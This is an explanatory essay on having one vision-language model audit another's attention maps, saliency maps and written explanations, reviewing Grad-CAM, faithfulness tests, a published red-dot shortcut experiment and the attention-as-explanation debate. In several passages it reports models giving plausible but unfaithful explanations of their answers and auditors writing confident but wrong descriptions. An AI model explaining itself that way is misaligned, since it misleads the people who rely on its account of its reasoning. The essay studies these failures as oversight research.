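# Using one vision-language model to audit another's attention and explanations

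## What it means for one model to audit another

A vision-language model is a program, trained on large collections of images and text, that takes an image with a question or instruction and answers in words. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and sometimes right for a bad reason. Each answer results from billions of arithmetic operations, so nobody can simply read off what produced it. Some researchers therefore use a second vision-language model, the auditor, to examine the first and report its faults. The auditor receives evidence about the audited model, such as an answer, a written explanation, a picture of which image regions carried weight in the computation, or readings from the model's internals. Much of the published work audits simpler systems, such as image classifiers that output only a label,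 and those results may not hold for a model that writes paragraphs.

### From pixels to an answer

In the textbook account in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a vision-language model has three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that joins them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and runs the vectors through layers in which patches exchange information. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and converts the resulting 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses.

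The results are visual tokens. Tokens are the units a language model computes with, and in text, a token is a word or part of a word. Each of Gemma 3's visual tokens represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a map drawn over those tokens can't show finer detail than that.

Other models turn images into tokens differently, so an auditing method that reads one model's internals may find nothing in the corresponding place in another. In Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network after the encoder merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and extra visual information also enters the first three layers of the language model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the maximum number of tokens per image can be set anywhere from 70 to 1,120, and the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate vision encoder but converts patches of 48 by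 48 pixels with a single matrix multiplication.

In the most common design, which Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, call early fusion, the visual tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence. The language model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

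$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A model generates a written explanation the same way it generates an answer, by repeatedly producing probable next tokens. The explanation may follow the answer as a justification or precede it as reasoning. Gemma 4, for example, has a thinking mode that writes a reasoning trace first. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation records what determined the answer.

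### Attention maps and saliency maps

Inside the layers, tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. For each token *i* a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token *i* to token *j* compares the query of the one with the key of the other:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

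*d* is the number of components in each vector. The weights of token *i* sum to one, and the layer uses them to mix the value vectors. If a visual token has a weight of 0.3, its value vector makes up 30 per cent of the mixture. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

An attention map is a picture of these weights. To make one, a researcher picks a text token, takes its weights on the visual tokens, lays them out in the original grid and stretches the grid over the photograph. Every head, layer and text token has its own map, so people usually average or combine them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a common method called attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, to see which regions Gemma 3's vision encoder uses.

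A token can have a large attention weight without influencing the model's prediction, although the word "attention" suggests otherwise. Its value vector may contribute almost nothing, or later layers may cancel its contribution. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) criticizes plain rollout for highlighting tokens with high weights even though they may not have influenced the prediction.

A saliency map starts from the other end. It takes a particular output and credits image regions for it. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that scans a picture with learned filters. Each filter *k* yields a grid of activations *A^k*, of height *H* and width *W*. In the restatement by Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, the method takes the score *y^c* of a class *c*, say "cat",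 and computes how fast that score would change with each activation. The average over the grid is the filter's importance:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{uv}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map *L^c* adds up the filters' grids, each multiplied by its importance, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for "cat" remains. The same network produces a different map for "dog", whereas a plain attention map from an image classifier does not depend on the class.

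Modern vision-language models have no filter grids of this kind, so applying Grad-CAM to them requires choosing which layer stands in for the grid and which gradients supply the weights. Wall and colleagues worked through the options on a standard transformer classifier and one photograph of a terrier, and counted well over 100 defensible maps. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Of the 175 papers they audited, 101 cited nothing beyond the original method or its relatives for convolutional networks. An auditor who receives "the Grad-CAM map" of a transformer therefore has one of many possible maps, and quite possibly the one that looked best to whoever made it.

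Dong and Crisan use a hybrid method that multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient, which keeps the weights that also mattered to the output. The resulting map attributes the output to regions, so it counts as a saliency map. The literature uses "attention map" and "saliency map" loosely. For example, *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention map" for the maps produced by Grad-CAM and similar methods.

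### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and every cat photograph in its training set had a small red dot in the top right corner. The dot predicts the label perfectly, so the model may learn to detect the dot and learn very little about cats. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Nguyen and colleagues trained real image classifiers on cat images marked this way. Now suppose the hypothetical model also explains its answers. Given a new photograph of a cat with the dot, it outputs "cat" and adds that the animal has whiskers. The explanation describes the photograph correctly but omits the dot, which produced the answer.

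An auditor can check whether the model's answer is correct by comparing it with a trusted label or by examining the photograph. The animal is a cat, as the model answered, so the model gets full marks on any accuracy test.

Checking whether an explanation is grounded, meaning true of the image, requires only the image and the explanation, not knowledge of how the audited model works. The explanation about whiskers passes this check. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) includes one that fails. A vision-language model had to tell the time of day in a photograph and answered "noon" when the right answer was "afternoon". It justified its answer by citing a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly put the sun at its peak. The clock existed, but the shadows did not show the sun at its peak, and an auditor with the photograph could have found that out.

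To check whether an explanation supports the answer, the auditor can put the image aside and judge whether the stated facts, if true, are a reason for the conclusion. Whiskers are some reason to think an animal is a cat, but dogs have them too. He and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an explanation should also exclude the rival answers. The noon explanation did poorly on that test because it mentioned the clock but not the time on it. The cat explanation passes if it only has to give some reason for the answer.

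The explanation is not faithful, because it does not report what produced the answer. The model would have output "cat" for a shaved cat with a dot, and perhaps for a dog with a dot.

If the model labels the dog "cat" and explains that there is a red dot in the corner, the answer is wrong and the explanation gives no sensible support for it, yet the explanation is both grounded and faithful. Scores on the first three questions, whether high or low, therefore cannot replace an answer to the fourth.

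In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish more clearly between plausible and faithful explanations, a distinction they took from earlier work. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. The whiskers explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

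Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to tell whether the explanation matched its workings would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve users' decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

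Their argument is about human readers, but it seems to apply to models too. A second model that reads "it has whiskers" beside a photograph of a cat has the same information as a person who reads it. The model may have learned in training that classifiers often rely on stray marks, and it may flag the dot for that reason. That would be a sensible guess about classifiers in general, but it wouldn't be evidence about this answer.

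Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested by erasing the parts that supposedly mattered most and seeing whether the output changes. More generally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires checks to be independent, meaning that they must be able to refute an explanation as well as confirm it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, points out that each measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Because any explanation simplifies what it explains, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for replacing yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of faithfulness, measured for a given task or kind of input.

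### Why use a model, and what it gets to see

The main reason to automate auditing is the volume of material. The language model in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so a 100-token answer produces 3,400 attention maps, even after averaging over heads, and a modest test set of 1,000 images produces 3.4 million. Reasoning traces add pages of text for each image. An earlier system, LangXAI, used a vision-language model to describe saliency maps in words, one image at a time, but Nguyen and colleagues object that somebody must still read and summarise the descriptions. Their own auditor gives scores, which a program can add up.

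Expertise is also scarce. Dong and Crisan concede that interpreting their maps can be more of an art than a science. That is a reason to want a model's help, but also a reason to doubt that its reading of the maps is conclusive. There is more reason for doubt if the auditor and the audited model share blind spots, because the check is then circular.

How much an auditor can find out depends on what it receives, which is often only the other model's outputs. The companies behind closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini do not release the internals, so Dong and Crisan could compare those two on accuracy but had to draw their maps from four open models. If the auditor also has the image, outputs are enough to check correctness, grounding and support, and the red-dot model passes all three checks.

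Saliency maps can give the auditor a hint about what the audited model relied on. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the auditor receives the predicted label and a copy of the photograph with everything blacked out except the regions the saliency map highlights. For the red-dot model, a good map would leave a black rectangle with a dot in the corner and the label "cat", which should lead the auditor to question the prediction. A map can also contradict the model's written explanation. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports multimodal models whose attention maps mark the right region while their text describes that region wrongly. This mismatch does not show that either the map or the text is a true account of how the model reached its answer.

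An auditor can inspect the internal activations of an open model directly. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort what can be studied into tokens, embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), neurons, layers and whole architectures. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* records how often each feature it extracts from Gemma 3 is active, how strongly, and on which words or image patches. These records would include a feature that responds to red dots, but they wouldn't establish whether the model's answer depends on that feature.

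To settle that, the auditor must be able to run interventions, experiments in which it changes something on purpose and observes the output. The change can be internal to the model. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), a vision-language model explains features of its own vision encoder, and the evidence comes from steering, which means deliberately altering those features.

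An auditor can also change the picture, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. *AnswerMap* (2026) cuts an image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time with a yes-or-no question, and builds a map from the probabilities of the answers. It then deletes the region where the map peaks, which should change the answer. For the red-dot model, two edited photographs would be enough, one of the cat with the dot painted out and one of a dog with the dot pasted on. If the label changes both times, the whiskers did not produce the answer, even if the explanation reads well.

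## Asking a second model to score attention maps

Painting out the red dot is a good test once somebody suspects the dot, and a saliency map can raise that suspicion. Researchers gradually arrived at the idea of having a second model score such maps. They first had models describe the maps in words.

### From captions to scores

*Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (2023) combined captions of heatmaps with explanations from a language model. Later that year, *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for ALBEF, an early vision-language model that answers questions about images. Because ALBEF is a vision-language model, this work is closer to auditing one than most of what followed.

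Their method, ZS-A2T (zero-shot attention to text), uses attention rollout to make one map of ALBEF's attention. It then blacks out every part of the photograph that falls below a threshold on that map. A separate language model, OPT, receives the question and ALBEF's answer and writes an explanation token by token. At each step OPT takes its 45 likeliest next tokens and completes a sentence from each. ALBEF's own encoders measure how well each sentence matches the masked photograph, and the method picks the token *c* with the highest total:

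$$p_{\text{OPT}}(c) + 0.7\, f(\hat I, \hat c)$$

Here *Î* is the masked photograph, *ĉ* is the completed sentence, and *f* is the quality of their match relative to the other candidates.

Salewski and colleagues decided against using an outside model such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, because CLIP would process images and text differently from ALBEF. That choice makes sense for translating ALBEF's attention into words but not for auditing it, because if ALBEF mistakes a mule for a horse, the component that selects the words makes the same mistake.

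Salewski and colleagues also checked how much the attention contributed, using CIDEr and SPICE to measure the texts' overlap with explanations that people had written for the same questions. When they used the whole photograph instead of the masked one, CIDEr fell only from 38.1 to 37.6, and SPICE rose from 10.5 to 10.8. Dropping the words "Answer and explain" from OPT's prompt cut CIDEr to 21.6, so the prompt shaped the text far more than ALBEF's attention did. They suspect that OPT may be able to produce a common-sense explanation from the question and answer alone, and they concede that the faithfulness of the text is hard to quantify. In one of their examples, the explanation given for an answer is that a person is tired, which refers to nothing visible in the picture.

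*LangXAI* (Hung Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model, GPT-4 Vision, to explain the outputs of other vision models that label images, locate objects or outline them. GPT-4 Vision received the photograph, the saliency map, the prediction and the correct answer, and wrote a description for lay users. An expert labelled five samples for each of the three tasks. GPT-4 Vision's descriptions scored between 0.86 and 0.93 against the expert's on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and has a maximum of about 1. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 Vision can read a saliency map, because two texts about the same photograph and label will resemble each other whatever the map shows, and the evaluation included no deliberately wrong maps.

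There was some reason to worry that a model would misread attention maps. *Faithful Attention Explainer* (2024) reports that GPT-4, given a heatmap of where people had looked in a picture of a bird, mistook the belly or breast for the head. This is one anecdote about human gaze, but it shows that an auditor can write fluently about a location and still get it wrong.

### The pipeline step by step

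The pipeline that Nguyen and colleagues posted in August 2025 produces a number for every image. The auditor is a vision-language model, but the audited models are image classifiers and, in one comparison, segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel.

The pipeline runs the classifier on a photograph and computes a saliency map, in the main experiments with Grad-CAM on the classifier's last layer. Every pixel gets a value *v* between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues worry that laying the map over the photograph in colour, as is usual, hides features that the auditor needs in order to recognise the object. They turn the map into a mask instead:

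$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})\big)}$$

They multiply each pixel of the photograph by its *M*, so a value near 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and a value near 0 blackens it. A pixel with *v* equal to β keeps half its brightness, and α sets how sharply *M* changes around that point. In the main comparison, α is 25 and β is 0.4. For a pixel with *v* = 0.3, the exponential is exp(25 × 0.1), or about 12.2, so *M* is 1/13.2, or about 0.08, and the pixel is almost black. For *v* = 0.5, the exponential is exp(−2.5), or about 0.08, so *M* is about 0.92 and the pixel barely changes. This difference of 0.2 on the map is enough to determine whether the auditor can see that part of the photograph.

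The auditor receives the masked photograph and the predicted label, but not the correct label. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini or Gemini-1.5-flash, small models from 2024 that are far behind current ones. The auditor writes five or six sentences about what the classifier seems to use and gives a score from 0 to 5. A 0 means the highlighted regions are irrelevant to the object, a 2 means they capture only a small part of it, and a 5 means they cover the entire object and nothing else.

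A program then sorts the images into a four-cell matrix by whether the prediction is right and whether the score is above a threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report. A right prediction counts as "correct" if the score is high and as a "misunderstood object" if it is low. The red-dot model should end up in the "misunderstood object" cell. When the prediction is wrong, a high score means that the classifier "attends to the wrong object", and a low score means that it has a "lack of understanding".

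The scale gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. A classifier can recognise a cat by its face alone, and an accurate map of that classifier's attention should get a 2. Segmentation models had average scores between 3.52 and 3.98, and classifiers between 3.00 and 3.45. This is probably because a segmentation model must label every pixel of the object, so its map naturally covers more of it. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to stronger attention in segmentation models.

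The results for the four ImageNet classifiers are odder still, because the average scores run in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. ConvNeXt-tiny was right on 95.5 per cent of the images and had the lowest average score, 3.00. ResNet18 was right on only 69.5 per cent and had the highest, 3.45. MaxViT and EfficientNet lie between them, again in reverse order. Four models are too few for a rule, and accurate classifiers may really use stranger cues. It is also possible that last-layer Grad-CAM maps suit an old design like ResNet better than newer ones, or that the auditor misreads compact maps. The matrix puts all three cases in the same cell, "misunderstood object", even though only the first is a fault in the classifier. (Attention may be a poor guide to correctness in vision-language models as well: *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports almost no relation in three of them.)

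The auditor's instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues print in an appendix, contain leading statements. The prompt for masked photographs includes the sentence "The model is attempting to focus on the object", and the one for ordinary heatmaps has "The model's focus is on the object". But the auditor is supposed to find out whether the classifier uses the object. The grammar of the heatmap prompt suggests that "object" may be a slot for the predicted label. If so, an auditor examining the red-dot model would start by assuming that the model is at least trying to use the cat.

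Nobody knows how much this wording affected the scores. One way to find out would be to send the auditor the usual prompt with an uninformative picture. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language judges that compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, runs a control of this kind by replacing every output with a grey tile and measuring how much the judge's accuracy changes. Nguyen and colleagues report no such control, but they did try a shorter and a longer prompt with Gemini, which changed its correlation with human scores from 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.53. They call the difference statistically insignificant but still conclude that prompt quality matters.

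### Agreement with human scores

For the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues collected 200 random images and computed Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 and MaxViT. They scored the maps by hand, averaged their scores, and correlated the averages with the auditor's scores. In a separate check, they read the auditor's texts and accepted each one if its information was correct, it matched the predicted object, and its score was consistent with its justification.

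| Auditor | What it received | Correlation with human scores | Texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Masked photograph | 0.54 | 85.58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary heatmap | 0.53 | 75.62% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Masked photograph | 0.50 | 79.41% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Ordinary heatmap | 0.41 | 54.22% |

The annotators correlated with each other at 0.71 on average. The gap between 0.54 and 0.71 understates the difference, because the auditor's scores were compared with the annotators' average, which is less noisy than any one person's scores. An auditor that agreed with each annotator as well as they agree among themselves would correlate with the average of two annotators at about 0.77, and with the average of four at about 0.80. (The paper has four authors but does not give the number of annotators.) With 200 images, the 95 per cent interval around 0.54 is roughly 0.43 to 0.63,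 which is too wide to rank the two auditors.

The annotators had also built the pipeline, so their scores show whether the auditor applies the scale as its designers do. Independent annotators, such as radiologists or engineers looking for shortcuts, might have scored the same maps differently.

Masking made no real difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores, though it improved the texts of both auditors. Some of that improvement may come from the prompts, since the two conditions used different instructions and score descriptions. A smaller problem is that Nguyen and colleagues do not give the denominator for the acceptance rates, 85.58 and 79.41 per cent. It cannot be exactly 200 texts, because shares of 200 are multiples of half a per cent.

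Even with masked photographs, about one in seven of GPT-4o-mini's texts and one in five of Gemini's failed the check. These errors matter because people find the text reassuring. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a pre-registered experiment with 128 participants, adding text from multimodal models to visual explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for participants who had seen the fewest such explanations before. Both measures are self-reported, and readers can feel that they understand and trust a description that is wrong.

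Nguyen and colleagues also correlated the human scores with three older measures and got 0.35 for deletion and insertion, 0.33 for average drop and 0.16 for AOPC. All three measures erase or restore parts of the image to test whether the map is faithful to the classifier, whereas the annotators rated whether the highlighted region was the right one for the task. A map that correctly exposed the red dot would do well on a deletion test and badly with a human rater. The low correlations are therefore not a defect in the older measures, and Nguyen and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult. I think an audit also needs a deletion test, because a low score from the auditor is evidence about the classifier only if the map is faithful to it.

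The mask settings mattered more than the choice of auditor. The correlation between Gemini's scores and the human scores was 0.50 with β at 0.4, 0.64 at 0.6 and 0.63 at 0.7. A higher β blackens more of the photograph, which may stop the auditor from recognising the object in regions that the classifier barely used. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the settings on the same images and human scores as in the main experiment, so 0.64 is the best of several results and would probably be lower on new images. They also report the α of the best setting as 25 in the text but 15 in the table.

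### The red-dot experiment

Nguyen and colleagues planted a fault to test whether the auditor would find it, since agreement with people doesn't show that it would. They trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on ordinary photographs and some on the set with the red dots. For each classifier, they ran the pipeline on 20 training images and computed an error rate, the share of images with a wrong prediction or a low score from the auditor. This rate correlated with the type of training at −0.70 across the 31 classifiers.

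They interpret this to mean that a higher error rate makes training on marked images more likely. The minus sign fits that reading only if ordinary training has the higher code, for instance 1 for ordinary and 0 for marked. With the opposite coding it would mean that the marked classifiers looked healthier. Nguyen and colleagues do not state the coding, but the averages in their appendix settle the direction:

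| Training images | Right, high score | Right, low score | Wrong, high score | Wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Red dot on cats | 50.5% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 0% |

The error rate combines the auditor's verdicts with the classifiers' plain mistakes, which can be counted from the correct labels without an auditor. The paper doesn't report a correlation for low scores alone, which would have isolated the auditor's contribution. The error rate averages 28.7 per cent for the ordinary classifiers and 49.5 per cent for the marked ones. Low scores account for 18.4 points of that 20.8-point difference, so most of the signal seems to come from the auditor.

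The scores still only roughly separate classifiers with a planted fault from those without. The auditor gave low scores to more than a quarter of the correct answers from classifiers without a planted fault, and high scores to half of the images from classifiers with one. If the two groups were about equal in size and their error rates were normally distributed, a correlation of this strength would leave about one classifier in six on the wrong side of the best cut-off. Small samples may explain most of this overlap. With only 20 images per classifier, chance alone shifts an error rate by about ten percentage points, roughly the spread within each group that the correlation implies. A few hundred images per classifier might separate the groups much better.

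It is also unclear what the high scores for marked classifiers mean. The auditor may have missed the dot, or the classifier may have used the cat's face as well as the dot on those images. Nguyen and colleagues do not report painting out the dots to see which classifiers depended on them. A sounder design would confirm that each marked classifier had learned to use the dot. They also do not compare the auditor with a simple program, such as one that measures how much of the map's weight falls inside an outline of the cat.

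The choice of training images mattered because they contained the dot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to identify sheep by a coloured patch and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes could not show an auditor the cause, because the patch was not in the picture. The mistakes were still a warning, and finding them required only clean test photographs and correct labels. Scoring maps is most useful when the shortcut appears in all the available images, because accuracy then stays high on all of them and gives no such warning.

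### When the audited model is a vision-language model

No published study seems to have used a second vision-language model to score another's attention or saliency maps. ZS-A2T works on a vision-language model but uses that same model to guide the text. The 2025 pipeline has a separate auditor but applies it to classifiers and segmentation models. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) also puts a model's evidence into words, using CLIP, but the model it explains is an image classifier.

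The closest case is *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), though its judge model rates written explanations rather than attention maps. A multimodal language model classifies images with the help of a few labelled examples and explains its choice, and the judge rates the explanation from 1 to 5 on nine scales. To validate the judge, three researchers scored a sample by hand with the same rubrics. This can show whether the judge applies the rubrics as people would, but not whether the rubrics identify unfaithful explanations.

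*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate explanations more generally. The audited models make predictions from tables of data, such as measurements of tumours. The judge rates each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.693. One of the eight qualities is faithfulness, but the judge sees only the explanation, the prediction and some context, and can't run the model, so it can rate only how faithful the explanation looks. Agreement with human raters doesn't fix this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020, people can't judge faithfulness from reading an explanation either.

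Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 multimodal models stand in for the participants of five earlier user studies. They gave the models feature attributions as numbers in text, so this too is no test of map reading, but their reasoning about scores applies to it. They do not expect a model's average score for an explanation to match the human average, and they ask only whether the model ranks explanations in the same order. Write μ for the human average and ε for the model's error on a given kind of explanation. The model is certain to preserve the order of explanations *i* and *j* if

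$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

If a model scores too high by the same amount every time, its errors cancel when scores are compared, so the order stays the same. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that still show the same room as warmer. When the human averages are close together, even small differences in error can reverse the order. In the study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but only five did so clearly.

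The red-dot result is a comparison of this kind. The rate of 49.5 per cent stands out only in comparison with the 28.7 per cent for classifiers with ordinary training, which the same auditor scored. Someone auditing a single deployed model usually has no ordinarily trained version to compare it with. Without one, the same rate could mean a shortcut, a strict auditor or a saliency method that suits the model badly.

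A vision-language model would also be harder to map than a classifier, because each token of its answer has its own map. Wall and colleagues say that anyone who supports a claim about grounding with Grad-CAM should specify the text that the map explains, the tokens involved, and how they combined words, heads and layers. The auditor would need the same information to distinguish a map for "noon" from a map for "the".

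The scoring scale would have to change as well. When the question is what time a clock shows, the hands are the right evidence, but a map that highlights them earns a 2 because they are a small part of the object. When the question is how many birds are on a wire, the evidence is spread over several objects. When the question is whether there is a dog in the picture and the right answer is no, the model has to process the whole scene, and no region is the correct one. Somebody would have to specify which regions are sufficient evidence for each question. If the auditor selects those regions itself, any mistake it makes about the picture carries over into its score for the other model.

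## What an attention map can reveal about an error

A good scoring scale doesn't help if the attention map lacks the evidence the auditor needs. The dispute about what attention weights reveal began with text-only models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a vector at each position. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network predicts from that average. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, such as how much removing a word changes the prediction. Moving the weight to different words should also change the prediction.

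Neither was consistently true. For film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 means both rank the words in the same order. In one review that the network rated as almost certainly negative, the word "waste" had a large weight. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the rating practically unchanged. Someone who saw only the second map would have a very different idea of what produced the rating.

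They suspect that the trouble comes from mixing information between words. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so its weight doesn't apply to that word alone. In simpler networks that don't mix words, the correlation on the same reviews rose to about 0.65. Vision-language models also mix information, because patches exchange it inside the visual encoder. A large weight on the visual token covering a dog's neck therefore doesn't show that the neck's pixels mattered.

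Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without changing the rest of the network, which does not show that any trained network would distribute its attention that way. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention weights can explain a text classifier's predictions. The simplest gives every word the same weight. On a set of news articles, this lowered the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the predictions hardly needed the learned weights and those weights could hardly explain them. Another test retrains the classifier from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. In a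 set of hospital records, they varied a great deal for patients without diabetes.

In the third test, a simpler network that processes each word in isolation received the attention weights as a guide. On the film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the original weights contained useful information about which words matter. In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This was possible, although the attention could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's method suggested. When the simpler network used the weights from one of these trained networks, its score was 0.700, much lower than with equal weights.

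The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but they accept that the alternative networks should make researchers hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account. An auditor needs a faithful account to find the cause of an answer.

Attention can also look the same whether or not a model makes a mistake. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a text-only language model was told not to use a particular word. The average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied.

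### Maps that barely depend on the model

Saliency maps should do better, since they attribute a particular output to regions of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed requiring that the map change when the model does. For the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient-based explanation consists of the two weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a real network, the test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compares the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the trained network's, the map does not show what the model learned in training.

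A companion test trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

Such maps can still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an edge detector, which produces a coherent picture unrelated to the model's decision. Given a photograph of a cat, it would trace the cat for both the red-dot classifier and a sound one. An auditor that rewards maps for covering the object would rate both classifiers well, because its scores would reflect the photograph rather than how each classifier made its decision.

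It is less clear which methods meet this requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation test depend on the data. Its tasks used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because its maps highlighted the decisive object and differed visibly from the maps of a random network. This makes sense, because almost any map will highlight the object in a photograph that contains only one. Whoever prepares maps for an auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of images and questions the audit will use.

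Passing the check still doesn't mean that a map will expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know what to look for. Saliency-type attributions were ineffective, as were explanations based on concepts and on influential training images. The methods did especially badly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also signalled reliance on an artefact in models that did not rely on it, so an auditor that trusted them would report faults that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

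*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the milder claim that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It tests this by comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it needs a shortcut-free model, as the red-dot experiment does. The red dot is also an easy shortcut to map because it is small, visible and always in the same corner. A blur has no specific location, so if a map highlights the background, the cause could be the blur, the grass or the sky.

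### Sharp attention and wrong answers

All of these image studies audited classifiers. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B) are more likely to be right when their attention is concentrated. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, by largely the same group, reports the same experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

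For each layer, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens. This gives every image patch *s* a share *m_s* of the attention, and the shares sum to one. The spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_s \log m_s$$

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. If all the attention is on one patch, *H* is 0, and if it is spread evenly, *H* is log 576, or about 6.36. The cluster count measures fragmentation. It is the number of separate groups of adjacent patches in the top 30 per cent of the attention, minus one, so that a single focus scores 0.

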